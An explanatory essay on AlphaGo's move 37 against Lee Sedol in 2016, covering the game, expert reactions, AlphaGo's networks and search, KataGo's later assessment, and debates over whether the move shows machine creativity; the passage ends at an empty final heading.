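# AlphaGo's Move 37 and the arguments built on it about superhuman AI

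## The match in Seoul and how move 37 was received

AlphaGo, a computer program for the board game Go, played move 37 in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second game of its match against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. DeepMind, a London research company that Google had bought two years earlier, built the program. Expert commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Writers on artificial intelligence have cited the move ever since, some as evidence that a machine can be creative, others as a warning that a strong enough machine may act on plans that people can't follow or check. Both uses rely on the idea that the move was alien to human play.

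### Territory and the fifth line

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it by occupying every empty point next to it or its group. Players usually aim for territory, the empty points they have surrounded by the end. Black moves first, so White receives points in compensation, which were set at 7.5 in Seoul.

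Territory is easiest to surround in the corners, harder along the sides and hardest in the middle, because the edge of the board forms part of the boundary. Players therefore describe a stone by its distance from the nearest edge. Stones on the third line are mostly for territory, and a solid row of them has two empty points beneath each stone. Stones on the fourth line are more for influence, meaning support for fights further in, and an opponent can often get in underneath them. If the opponent doesn't, a fourth-line row holds three points per stone, which players had long thought was too much to let the other side have. The fifth line had no settled use. *Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a web page about the move, calls it "the orphan line", too high for territory and too low for influence.

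A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side towards the centre. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the move is meant to press the opponent downwards and reduce that stone's influence. Usually the target is on the third line and the hit lands on the fourth. The defender crawls along the third line and collects a thin strip of territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. If the hit lands on the fifth line instead, the defender crawls along the fourth and collects half as much territory again. Such a hit therefore seems to give the opponent what the technique is meant to deny.

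### Game two

Lee had just turned 33, held the top professional rank of nine dan and had won 18 international titles. "I thought it would be an easy victory," Lee recalls in *8 years later*. He had some reason to be confident. The only public evidence of AlphaGo's strength was its 5–0 win in October 2015 over the European champion Fan Hui, a two-dan professional, and experts had found errors in its play. Lee could not see the further training that DeepMind had given the program in the five months since those games.

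The match was five games regardless of the score, with a prize of one million dollars. Each player had two hours a game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods (*byo-yomi*). Aja Huang, a DeepMind engineer, sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* puts the audience at 60 million in China and 100,000 on the English-language stream. AlphaGo won the first game on 9 March.

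AlphaGo played Black in the second game and made several surprising moves before move 37. At move 13 it played at the top of the board instead of extending from its group at the bottom, which professionals regarded as necessary. At move 15 it made a peep, a threat to cut two enemy stones apart, much earlier than usual. O Meien, a multiple title holder who was in Seoul for the match and published a book on Go programs in 2017, found move 29 stranger still. According to Fairbairn's English summary of the book in *O Meien on AlphaGo*, a 2019 forum thread, O thought that hardly any professional would have approved of move 29 and doubted that he would even have glanced at it himself.

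Go records letter the columns from the left, skipping I, and number the rows from the bottom, so column Q is the fourth line from the right edge and column P is the fifth. With move 36, Lee placed a white stone at Q11 to stake out the right side between his stones above and below it. AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally below Q11 towards the centre. Some accounts, including *Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, put the move at K10, but the game record shows P10. K10 is the centre of the board, six columns away from Lee's stone.

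Press reports said Lee left the room after AlphaGo played move 37, and one of the English-language commentators guessed that he had gone to wash his face. According to one reporter, he thought for nearly 15 minutes after he returned. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog essay drafted before the third game, says he used over 15 of his remaining 95 minutes.

Most observers would have expected Lee to reply at Q10, taking the offered territory along the side. He instead chose P11, directly above AlphaGo's stone, and pushed out towards the top and centre. AlphaGo extended to O10, Lee jumped to N12, and with move 41 AlphaGo left the area to start a fight in the lower left. It returned at move 63 and took Q10. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, White's border on that stretch of the right side had retreated two lines towards the edge by the closing phase. Lee never got all the territory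 that the shoulder hit had appeared to give him, though a great deal of later play also contributed to that. He resigned after 211 moves, according to *AlphaGo*, an index of the program's game records.

### What the experts said, in order

The English-language commentators were Michael Redmond, an American nine-dan professional, and Chris Garlock, managing editor of the *American Go E-Journal*. Redmond first thought that somebody had transmitted the move wrongly. A commenter in *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes the video: Redmond puts the stone on the demonstration board where AlphaGo had played it, then moves it elsewhere because he is sure it could not belong there. Redmond called the move "a very surprising move". The remark quoted most often in later retellings, "I thought it was a mistake", was evidently Garlock's, though it is now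 attributed to Redmond. Redmond said that P7 would have been more normal, since it supports Black's stones in the lower right and prepares to dispute the side from below.

Fan Hui was watching in the same hotel. He also found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. "It's not a human move," he told a reporter. "I've never seen a human play this move." He repeatedly called it beautiful. His account is the best evidence of how quickly an expert could change his mind about the move, but he was not a typical expert, because he had spent the months since his own defeat playing against AlphaGo and advising the team that built it. He also gave this account after the program had won.

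Others reached a similar reading the same day without that experience. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, Kierulf (2016) argued on 10 March that the shoulder hit made sense of the earlier oddities. Together with move 29, it turned the neglected group at the bottom and the premature peep into a working position, which even ended up with ten points of territory. In a later retelling, Go Magic also describes the stone as linking distant parts of the board and supporting several weak groups at once. On this view, the move was strange mainly if one looked only at the right side.

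There is little evidence for the story that Chinese professionals laughed at the move. In emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a user called Shenoute mentioned seeing comments about a move that made Gu Li, one of China's strongest players, and some colleagues laugh and rate it at the level of a four- or five-dan professional. Shenoute asked whether the shoulder hit was the move in question, and nobody in the replies produced the original remark. Garlock (2016), in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, reported that September that Gu and Zhou Ruiyang, another nine-dan, had later worked through the whole match with Fan.

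An Younggil, an eight-dan professional who wrote a commentary on the game, was less enthusiastic about move 37 than Fan, but much more so than the professionals who laughed in the forum story. He called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", which is a weaker claim than "not human". He called Lee's answer "exquisite" and reserved "brilliant" for three much later AlphaGo moves, 151, 157 and 159.

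O Meien, who had a year or so to think about it, was more grudging. Fairbairn reports that he could find little good in Black's position "in concrete terms", beyond a centre that was slowly turning black. He was reluctant to call AlphaGo's central strategy correct, but thought the program had shown that one could play that way and get away with it.

### Had anyone played it before?

Fan was describing his own memory, and there is no reason to doubt him, but his statement is less reliable as a claim about all of human Go. On the day of the game, the Go writer Robert Jasiek remarked in emeraldemon's thread that Takemiya Masaki, a former world champion famous for building enormous frameworks in the centre, would have approved. According to Jasiek, Takemiya had played reducing moves as high as the sixth line, which force the opponent to take fourth-line territory. He had also answered a stone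 on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges of a corner, with one on the 5-5 point.

The second of these is a shoulder hit on the fifth line against a fourth-line stone. It happens in a corner, where the surroundings are different, and Jasiek cited no particular game. Still, it means that professional play already included both the shape and the trade of fourth-line territory for influence in the centre.

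The preference behind that trade predates Takemiya. Rapley (2025) recounts in *Shinfuseki* that in the autumn of 1933 the young players Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen launched a new opening style that stressed speed, scale and the centre of the board over the slower methods of the time. Later players kept only some of this. Fairbairn observes in *alphago self-analysis by fan hui* that Takemiya's ideas agree well with AlphaGo's preferences, but that almost no professionals followed him, since nearly all preferred to take territory.

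The same post gives an example of how far a professional's sense of what nobody plays can differ from the record. As a student, Chang Hao, a leading Chinese professional, learned that a certain attaching move in the corner was fit only for handicap games or emergencies. Fairbairn found more than a thousand games with it in a database of professional play, going back to the 1930s. This was a different move from the one at P10.

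None of this includes an earlier professional game with the same exchange on the side of the board in a comparable position. Japanese press coverage later treated the shoulder hit against a fourth-line stone as the standard example of a new opening move from AI, and dated its first appearance to this game. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, wrote in the LessWrong discussion that professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that this kind of exchange could be good in this kind of position. He did not think the move differed in kind from the surprising moves of top human players, who also find moves that strong amateurs would never consider. DeepMind put the chance that a human would choose the move at about one in ten thousand, which also makes it very unusual but not impossible. So "no human would play it" was close to true of professionals in that position in March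 2016, but it is false if it means that the idea was foreign to human Go.

### Who was ahead, and the rest of the match

At the press conference, Lee said that he had been surprised the day before, but now "I am speechless". He called the game "a very clear loss on my part" and said that at no point had he felt he was leading. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) also reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point, when the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

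Not all the commentators accepted that picture. An Younggil thought that control of the game had changed hands several times before the endgame. Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean nine-dan quoted in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made in overtime, after playing safe for most of the game. According to a viewer's comment under *AlphaGo to Zero*, a later video review by Redmond, the first move Lee regretted was move 48, on the other side of the board from move 37, where he chose E5 over F4. None of them says that move 37 won the game. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* denies that it did, and argues that the move hurt Lee by unnerving him. The long think also used up time, and he played the last quarter of the game at a minute a move. The essay also asks who, other than AlphaGo, could now check the human verdicts.

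AlphaGo won the third game on 12 March, and with it the match. In the fourth game, a day later, Go Magic estimates that it led by roughly ten points when Lee, as White, played move 78. This move was a wedge, a stone placed between enemy stones, and it exposed weaknesses in a black position that had looked secure. AlphaGo's next move was a mistake. It continued to play badly and resigned after 180 moves. Analysts using stronger programs have since concluded that the wedge should not have worked, but AlphaGo did not find the refutation.

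Lee's one win drew more attention in Korea than his three defeats. Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) write in *Challenge Match*, DeepMind's commentary on the games, that it led every news bulletin for two days. Lee thought a win with Black would be worth more, so he asked to play Black in the last game, and Hassabis agreed. The game on 15 March stayed close until late. Lee resigned after 280 moves, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

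## How AlphaGo found the move and how stronger programs rate it

In January 2016, six weeks before the match, David Silver, Aja Huang and colleagues described AlphaGo's design in the journal *Nature*. Its parts were mostly familiar individually. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a note written after a lecture on the program at Cornell, calls them fairly standard, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* credits known techniques and very good engineering. The way the parts were combined matters for move 37 because the program played the move even though one part, which had learned to imitate people, gave it almost no chance.

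The rules of Go are exact, so a computer could in principle check every continuation to the end of the game. Dean estimates that this would mean searching about 10³⁶⁰ positions, based on about 150 moves per game and 250 choices at each move. AlphaGo searched only a tiny fraction of them. One neural network narrowed the moves to consider at each turn, and another estimated who was winning, so the search could stop long before the end of the game.

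### Learning from people, then from self-play

The first of these, the policy network, takes the board as input in the form of a 19-by-19 grid with 48 entries for each point, such as the colour of the stone there and how many empty points border its group. Its 13 layers convert this input into a probability for every legal move.

DeepMind first trained the network to predict the moves people play. The examples were nearly 30 million positions from about 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, each paired with the move the human chose. Training adjusted the network to give that move a higher probability. On positions it had not seen before, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%, according to *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis's announcement of the program. This stage of training did not reward winning. The *Nature* paper reports that the best earlier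 network trained only to imitate people, playing without any search, had won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program of amateur strength.

A copy of the network then improved through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made all the moves it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. This is crude because it also rewards terrible moves in won games, but the errors tend to cancel over many games. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, reports 10,000 batches of 128 games in a single day. AlphaGo's improved network, also without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi.

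That network then played another 30 million games against itself to produce training data for the value network, which takes a position and returns a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind took one position from each game and trained the value network to predict the result. Neighbouring positions in a game are nearly alike and share a result, so a network trained on all of them could memorise games. The value network learned from games between programs, and human play affected it only indirectly, through the network from which self-play had started.

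AlphaGo also had a much simpler policy for quickly playing games out to the end. It chose the same move as the human player only 24% of the time, but it took two millionths of a second per move, compared with three thousandths of a second for the full policy network.

### How the search chooses a move

During a game, AlphaGo ran many simulations from the current position. Each simulation followed a line of play through the tree of continuations, choosing moves for both sides, until it reached a position at the tree's edge. The program scored that position by averaging the value network's evaluation with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game, then added the score to the record of every move along the line. Once a position had enough visits, the program added its continuations to the tree, so the tree grew where the search went most often. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the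 move with the most visits. It didn't choose by average score alone because a high average from three or four visits could be luck, whereas a move rarely collects thousands of visits unless its scores stay good.

At each step inside the tree, the search picked the move with the highest score, which the *Nature* paper defines as follows:

score = Q + u, where u = c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, or 0 if there have been none. P is the policy network's probability for the move. n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Plaat gives c as 5 and notes that earlier Go programs used values below 0.75 or close to zero.

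The term u is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. It starts higher for moves that the policy network favours, shrinks whenever the search tries the move, and grows slowly while the search tries others. A set of university lecture notes, also titled *AlphaGo*, gives a simpler rule without the square root. The square root ensures that the search tries every legal move if it runs long enough. Without it, an untried move's bonus would stay at c × P, so the search might never try a move like P10, whose P is tiny.

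Oddly, the P in the formula came from the first policy network, which imitated people, although the self-play version was much stronger. Plaat reports the team's guess that the first network spread its probability over a wider range of good moves, while the stronger one concentrated it on a single move, but thinks the question needs more work. In the published design, then, the search started from predictions of which moves people would play.

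An example with invented numbers shows what this meant for an unlikely move. Suppose c is 5 and the unlikely move has a P of 0.0001, while its rival has a P of 0.3, half of all the visits and a steady Q of 0.1. Before its first visit, the unlikely move scores 0.0005 × √N, and the rival scores 0.1 plus a bonus of about 3/√N. After 10,000 simulations, the unlikely move scores 0.05 and the rival 0.13, so the search still doesn't try the unlikely move. The scores meet at about 0.113 after some 51,000 simulations, and the unlikely move gets its first visit.

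That visit halves the move's bonus. If the new position is evaluated at 0, an even game, the move now scores about 0.057 and doesn't get a second visit until roughly 183,000 simulations. If the position is evaluated at 0.2, and later visits confirm this, the move outscores its rival every time and the search keeps choosing it. It would still need a run of about 26,000 visits to overtake the rival and become the move that AlphaGo plays. The *Nature* paper says the match program searched for longer when the most-visited move and the move with the best average were different, which helps in such cases.

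So a low P delays the search in reaching a good move, sometimes for too long, but doesn't affect how the program evaluates the move once the search gets there. DeepMind has put AlphaGo's speed at 60,000 positions a second. At that speed, 50,000 simulations could take anywhere from a second to a few minutes, depending on whether one simulation counts as a single position or as the hundreds it can pass through.

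### The version that played in Seoul

The *Nature* paper describes the program that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. By March 2016 DeepMind had improved both networks and the search, and moved the program to 48 of Google's tensor processing units, chips designed for neural networks. In DeepMind's tests, the March version won more than half its games against the October version even after giving it a head start of three or four stones.

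The constant of 5 may have changed too. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind tuned the search automatically. A program proposed settings, tried them in 50 games against a fixed opponent, and used the results to choose the next settings. Two rounds of tuning before the match raised the win rate against an untuned copy from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. The settings it found were "very different" from those engineers had chosen by hand. The tuned settings included the exploration constants and the tempering of the network's output, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the search uses them. A move that the policy network put at one in ten thousand could therefore have entered the search with a noticeably different P.

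The policy network may also have been trained on different data by the Seoul match. Chen and colleagues describe how DeepMind produced training data for later policy and value networks by having AlphaGo play itself at around a quarter of a second per move. They don't say whether the policy network used in Seoul had learned from such games. If it had, its probability for P10 might have been well above the human one, and the long wait in the example would not apply.

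### Where one in ten thousand comes from

In March 2016, Silver gave *Wired* the figure as the chance that a human would have played the move, and DeepMind repeated it on Google's blog after the match. According to Dean, the engineers looked into the program and got the figure from the policy that imitated human players. So it is one network's prediction of human behaviour, not a professional's estimate or a count from actual games.

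A probability that low also doesn't show whether a move is brilliant or bad. With 36 stones on the board, there were 325 empty points, so a random choice would have given each about one chance in 325. The network rated P10 some thirty times less likely than that. But a network that predicts human moves well has to give nearly all the points tiny probabilities, because no strong player would consider most of them. Plenty of terrible moves in the same position presumably scored as low as P10, or lower.

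It also doesn't give the probability that AlphaGo would play the move, which depended on the search. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that AlphaGo's training involved randomness at several stages, such as the choice of earlier versions to play against. A second AlphaGo built the same way might have played somewhere else.

Plaat's chapter on AlphaGo calls the network's training games grandmaster games, but his appendix more accurately describes them as internet games. They came from KGS, where some users were professionals but most strong players were amateurs. The figure is therefore an estimate for strong online players, and it could be too high or too low for a player at Lee's level. Professionals might be more likely to play the move because they see possibilities that amateurs miss, or less likely because they have learned more thoroughly not to give away the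 fourth line. Even if the network's estimates for moves it rated this low were right on average, its estimate for this one could have been badly wrong. The figure doesn't support the claim on a Google Arts & Culture page that "no experienced human player would ever have played it".

DeepMind gave the same figure for move 78, Lee's wedge in the fourth game, and a member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the program had put the chance of that move at one in ten thousand. In this case the low estimate may have hurt AlphaGo. The search uses the same rule for the opponent's moves as for its own, so a reply with a tiny P gets few simulations, and the program may have examined hardly any continuations after the wedge before Lee played it. The same team member said it was hard to tell exactly which weakness had lost the game.

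### What KataGo makes of the position

KataGo's main developer has looked at move 37 with a recent version of his program. Its policy network gives the move, at P10, a probability of about 25% before any search, so it is one of the first moves the program considers. The network learned from self-play to predict the results of the program's own searches, not human moves, much as AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero did.

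This is evidence against the common idea that only very deep calculation could have found the move, and so is the developer's account of the position. There are no critical tactics around P10 to solve, and the shapes that result from the plausible replies are fairly obvious. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later. That takes a feel for positions, and he doubts that any program or person could do it by calculation alone.

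The 25% still depends partly on search, because a network trained on the results of millions of searches can immediately propose a move that an earlier program had to search for. If the AlphaGo of 2016 did start from a human-derived probability of one in ten thousand, it needed search to raise the move's standing at all, but only enough simulations to try such an unlikely move. The value network could then rate the position immediately, one move deep, and further visits only had to confirm the rating. So search probably did find the move, in the sense that it overcame a bias learned from human play.

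The developer reports that KataGo's evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's reply at P11 was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good. Another player who ran the game through KataGo similarly found that move 37, at P10, was very good but not the program's first choice, and that P11 was the best answer. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review of the game with KataGo, is slightly more favourable. KataGo's preferred line there was to exchange a move and a reply elsewhere, then play the same shoulder hit. These verdicts are compatible, since move 37 could be the right move played one exchange early. They also come from different versions of KataGo, and small differences between near-equal moves often change from one version to the next.

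The flat evaluation doesn't show that move 37 was ordinary, although people cite it as proof. A strong program's evaluation already assumes good play by both sides, so finding the best move leaves it unchanged, however hard the move was to find. It shifts noticeably only when a player makes a mistake or the program has missed something. A flat line through move 37 therefore shows that AlphaGo did not blunder and that Lee did not go wrong in reply. The better evidence against the move's reputation is that other moves were about as good as P10.

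This evidence makes it hard to argue that the move turned the game. If Lee's answer was sound and the evaluation stayed level, he must have lost the game somewhere else. Chen and colleagues' work on tuning AlphaGo at DeepMind gives a rough idea of where. They found that AlphaGo's games against itself were usually decided between moves 150 and 200. Games against a human may not follow the same pattern, but that range includes moves 151, 157 and 159, which An Younggil singled out as brilliant.

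Redmond went through the game again with Garlock in 2020. Viewers' comments under the recording, *AlphaGo to Zero*, dwell on the fight that AlphaGo started in the lower left at move 41. One viewer recalls that Takao Shinji, a leading Japanese professional, could not see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve there and thought at the time that White had clearly done better. Black's group looked heavy, meaning awkward to defend and too big to give up. Redmond explained that these stones were an asset because Black could squeeze White from the centre. The viewer found this the most convincing verbal explanation of why the result favoured Black, and suspected that Lee had misjudged the group as Takao had.

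Two other comments are about a black stone at D14, on the left side of the board. The Korean professional Myungwan Kim said during the match that if AlphaGo knew this move worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance.

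## Move 37 as an argument that machines can be creative

The best-known statement of this argument is Lee Sedol's own. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, he says he had thought the program was a machine that calculated probabilities, but move 37 changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." DeepMind still quotes the remark on its AlphaGo web page. In the same film, a DeepMind engineer calls AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees. The two remarks may be compatible, since Lee was describing what the program did on the board and the engineer was describing how it worked. Much of the later dispute is about which of these should count when judging whether a machine is creative.

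Just after the match in March 2016, DeepMind made the broader claim on Google's blog that AlphaGo could find solutions that people "either have been trained not to play or would not consider", and that similar programs might do the same outside Go. Move 37 is better described as a move people had been trained not to play than as one they would not consider, because strong players knew the shape and had learned not to give away the fourth line. DeepMind also discussed the move alongside Lee's move 78 and called AlphaGo "really a human achievement", since Lee and the engineers had pushed each other towards new ideas. *Wired* similarly interpreted the two moves as a sign that people and machines would make each other more inventive.

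### New, surprising and valuable

The usual argument is that an idea is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and Move 37 was all three, so AlphaGo is creative. The definition comes from Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), Boden explains that "new" can mean new to whoever has the idea or new in human history.

Move 37 was fairly new to professional Go, since earlier games seem to contain only similar moves. It is less clear that the move was new to AlphaGo, which may have often played fifth-line shoulder hits in its training games against itself. If so, AlphaGo discovered the move during training, some time before the match. David Silver also places the discovery in training. In a 2020 interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he describes self-play as a process that repeatedly tries strategies, keeps what works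 and accumulates millions of "micro discoveries" until a new idea emerges. He considers that process itself creative.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise and pairs each with a kind of creativity. The first is surprise at something unlikely, such as an outsider winning the Derby. The matching kind of creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. The second is surprise that an idea fits a style of thinking people already had. Boden calls such a style a conceptual space, and calls finding new things in it exploration. The third is astonishment at an idea that had seemed impossible. Producing such an idea requires transformation, which changes the conceptual space so that the idea becomes thinkable.

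Observers of move 37 reacted in all of these ways. By DeepMind's figure of one in ten thousand, the move was unlikely. Redmond assumed a transmission error, as if the move were impossible. Fan Hui found it odd but soon saw the point. His reaction is probably the best evidence here, and it suggests that the move was exploration, because an expert who can fit a move into the game that quickly doesn't need a new conception of the game to do it.

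Hassabis made value the deciding condition. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, which accompanied a 2019 exhibition, he points out that anyone can play an original move by playing at random, so a move is creative only if it is also effective. He thought move 37 qualified because it had decided the game. KataGo rates the move as very good but not as the turning point, which supports his view that it was effective but not his reason for it. Lee's move 78 did turn a game around, although a stronger program would have refuted it. Only move 37 has value if value means soundness, but move 78 has the better claim if value means effect on the result.

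Other players also took up AlphaGo's ideas, which is another sign of their value. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, from April 2017, describes an early invasion of the corner in which AlphaGo left out exchanges that the textbook sequence included. At least one professional had already tried this version in an official game. Kim Jiseok, one of Korea's top players, had won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's corner variations. One win is weak evidence, and neither idea is move 37. But professionals don't usually risk official games on moves they think are worthless. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), they later absorbed move 37 too.

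Even if the move was new, surprising and valuable, whether AlphaGo was creative also depends on how it arrived at the move. A program that chose its moves at random could have played the same one, and nobody would call that program creative. Boden allows that chance may produce ideas, provided that something then sorts the good ones from the rest, and she thought programs were weakest at this sorting. In 2004, people still had to choose the best images in programs that evolved them, because nobody could state aesthetic values precisely enough for a computer. Go doesn't have this problem because its rules determine who won, and AlphaGo's search and value network did the sorting without a person.

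Boden herself, in *Computer models of creativity* (2000), told sceptical readers that she agreed computers can't really be creative, though perhaps for other reasons. In her 2009 article of the same name, she says the question is philosophical and has no clear answer. Two common objections to machine creativity are that the creativity belongs to the programmers and that a machine without consciousness can't appreciate what it makes. The first is weak here, since DeepMind's engineers built the program but did not find the move themselves. The match in Seoul doesn't affect the second, which no Go move could settle.

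### A fixed game and a given goal

Another objection is that AlphaGo only searched a game that people had invented, for a goal that people had set. Boden once proposed a test that would support this. In a passage that *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes, she calls an idea merely novel if the rules behind familiar ideas could also have produced it, and genuinely creative only if they couldn't. The rules of Go can produce every legal move, so move 37 fails the test. But every move people have ever played fails it too, which suggests that the rules of Go are the wrong rules to use in the test.

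In *Three Types of Creativity*, the mathematician du Sautoy reports Boden's belief that exploration accounts for 97 percent of human creativity. The number can hardly be a measurement. His example of exploration is the classification of the finite simple groups. Mathematicians began with four axioms that define a group, a way of describing symmetries, and spent 150 years on the classification without changing the axioms. Nobody denies that the work was creative. But du Sautoy doubts whether a program could drop a constraint that all its data confirmed. He asks whether a computer that had only learned that squares are never negative would come up with the square root of minus one.

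Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, argues that AlphaGo transformed the conceptual space of Go as well as exploring it. On Boden's definition, that space is the disciplined way of thinking that players share, rather than the rulebook. It includes proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat". AlphaGo crawled along the second line and won. It also broke off standard corner sequences before professionals considered them finished, and came out ahead.

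Move 37 seems to have transformed the conceptual space of the people who studied AlphaGo's games, but not AlphaGo's own. For Boden, the deepest creativity means thinking something that one could not have thought before. AlphaGo could always have played P10, since its search ruled out no legal move, so it was exploring a space it already had.

Halina also compares AlphaGo with animals that solve problems by insight, such as a raven that works out, apparently without practice, how to haul up food on a string. Psychologists usually look for the ability to try out actions mentally before acting and the ability to understand things generally enough to use them in a new setting. AlphaGo's tree search resembles trying out actions mentally, but the program has no general understanding and can't adapt even to close variants of Go. Tibetan Go, for example, gives extra points to a player who holds all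 four corner points, a rule that a human player adjusts to after one sentence of explanation.

Still, AlphaGo may have benefited from learning without human teaching aids. Halina suggests that proverbs and set patterns help people learn but also cause functional fixedness, the habit of seeing a thing only in its usual role. In the classic experiment, people have to attach a candle to a wall with matches and a box of tacks, and few think of using the box as a shelf. Professionals may similarly have seen the fifth line only in its usual role.

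### From the move to a method of training

Many people in AI have concluded from move 37 that a program trained by reinforcement learning can surpass human experts, while one trained to imitate them can't. An imitating program is rewarded for matching the experts, so its training doesn't favor a move that none of them would choose. Reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success, can lead a program to favor any move that wins.

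The claim about imitation is a little too strong. A network that imitates thousands of players can play better than most of them, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out, and adding search makes it even stronger. Move 37 is also imperfect evidence, because AlphaGo began by imitating people.

AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind presented in 2017, is a cleaner case. It knew only the rules, started from random play and never saw a human game, so it couldn't have been imitating human players. Halina reports that it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, which shows that a program can reach superhuman strength without human games. The score doesn't show how much those games had been holding AlphaGo back, because DeepMind had also replaced the two networks with one and run the tree search during training as well as in play.

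Later programs also make move 37 look less surprising. KataGo, which learned in a similar way, suggests P10 before it has searched at all, so the move is close to routine for a program like that. Lee made a related point in a less famous remark from the documentary, which Halina quotes. He said he was most surprised to learn that moves people may have thought creative "were actually conventional".

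### "Move 37" becomes a common noun

In early 2025, AI companies were using reinforcement learning to train large language models on problems with checkable answers. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, called "Move 37" the word of the day in a post on X. He used it for any case in which an AI, through trial and error, discovers actions that are new, surprising and "secretly brilliant even to expert humans". He added that a machine could never do this by imitating experts. His definition is nearly the same as Boden's, but it also specifies how the machine is trained.

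Karpathy later had doubts about the method. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports his view that reward functions are unreliable, easy to game and poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. But in December 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he described training on verifiable rewards as a major new stage in building language models, in which the models had developed strategies that look like reasoning.

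Both views make sense if trial and error is only as good as the scoring. Go has an exact score. A computer can check a formal proof just as strictly and can at least test a piece of code, but it has no comparable way to judge an essay or a research idea. The lesson of Move 37 therefore applies much more safely to mathematics than to most of what people use language models for.

Others have used the phrase more loosely. In March 2026 Hassabis wrote that AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's agent for discovering algorithms, had "its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices. Dean doubts that AlphaEvolve descends conceptually from AlphaGo, despite the name. *Six misconceptions about large language models* keeps closer to the original sense. It treats the move as the standard example of a search that goes beyond human examples because an evaluator guides it, and distinguishes this from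 producing many varied outputs for people to filter.

### A higher bar

As the phrase spread, some researchers began to say that a real Move 37 would not be enough. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, January 2026) argues that language models can generalise from data and increasingly prove theorems, but can't jump to new axioms. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, takes general relativity as the test case. Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory, so he can't have got it by finding patterns in observations, and he can't have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, but would need a physically consistent model of the world to find those assumptions itself.

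In 2019, Hassabis asked only that an original move be effective. He set a higher standard in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), which also praised AlphaEvolve and came out ten years to the day after game two. There he calls move 37 "a glimpse" of what AI might do and says true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

He has also proposed testing whether a model trained on nothing later than 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, discusses a version with a cutoff of 1901 and special relativity as the goal, and predicts that the model would fail. According to the essay, a model might detect the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light, but it would keep absolute time and look for a repair within the old physics,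 because its sense of what is reasonable comes from that physics.

This is du Sautoy's worry about the square root of minus one again, and it is serious for a system that learns only from texts. It is less convincing for a system that also learns from trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, though physics has no final score to learn from. The test would also be hard to interpret, because the literature up to 1911 is tiny compared with what current models train on. A failure might only mean that the model had too little training data.

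In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, Zappulli argues that creativity is seeing reality in a new way, and that only a living, perceiving body can do this. No program could meet that condition. He draws the lesson from a story in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic of the Warring States period. Huizi receives an enormous gourd, finds it useless as a water container and as a ladle, and destroys it. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't float on the rivers in it. Zappulli faults Boden for describing creativity as operations on concepts one already has, which is close to what language models do.

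The gourd story is much like the one about the candle and the box of tacks, and it doesn't obviously count against AlphaGo. Huizi knew the customary uses of gourds much as professionals knew the customary uses of the fifth line, and AlphaGo found another use for that line. Zappulli's argument about what AlphaGo could perceive is stronger. AlphaGo's engineers had decided in advance which features of the board it would receive, which limited how far it could see the board in its own way. But that limit is a fact about one design, and the gourd story doesn't establish the further claim that seeing anew takes a living body.

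### The proofs of autumn 2026

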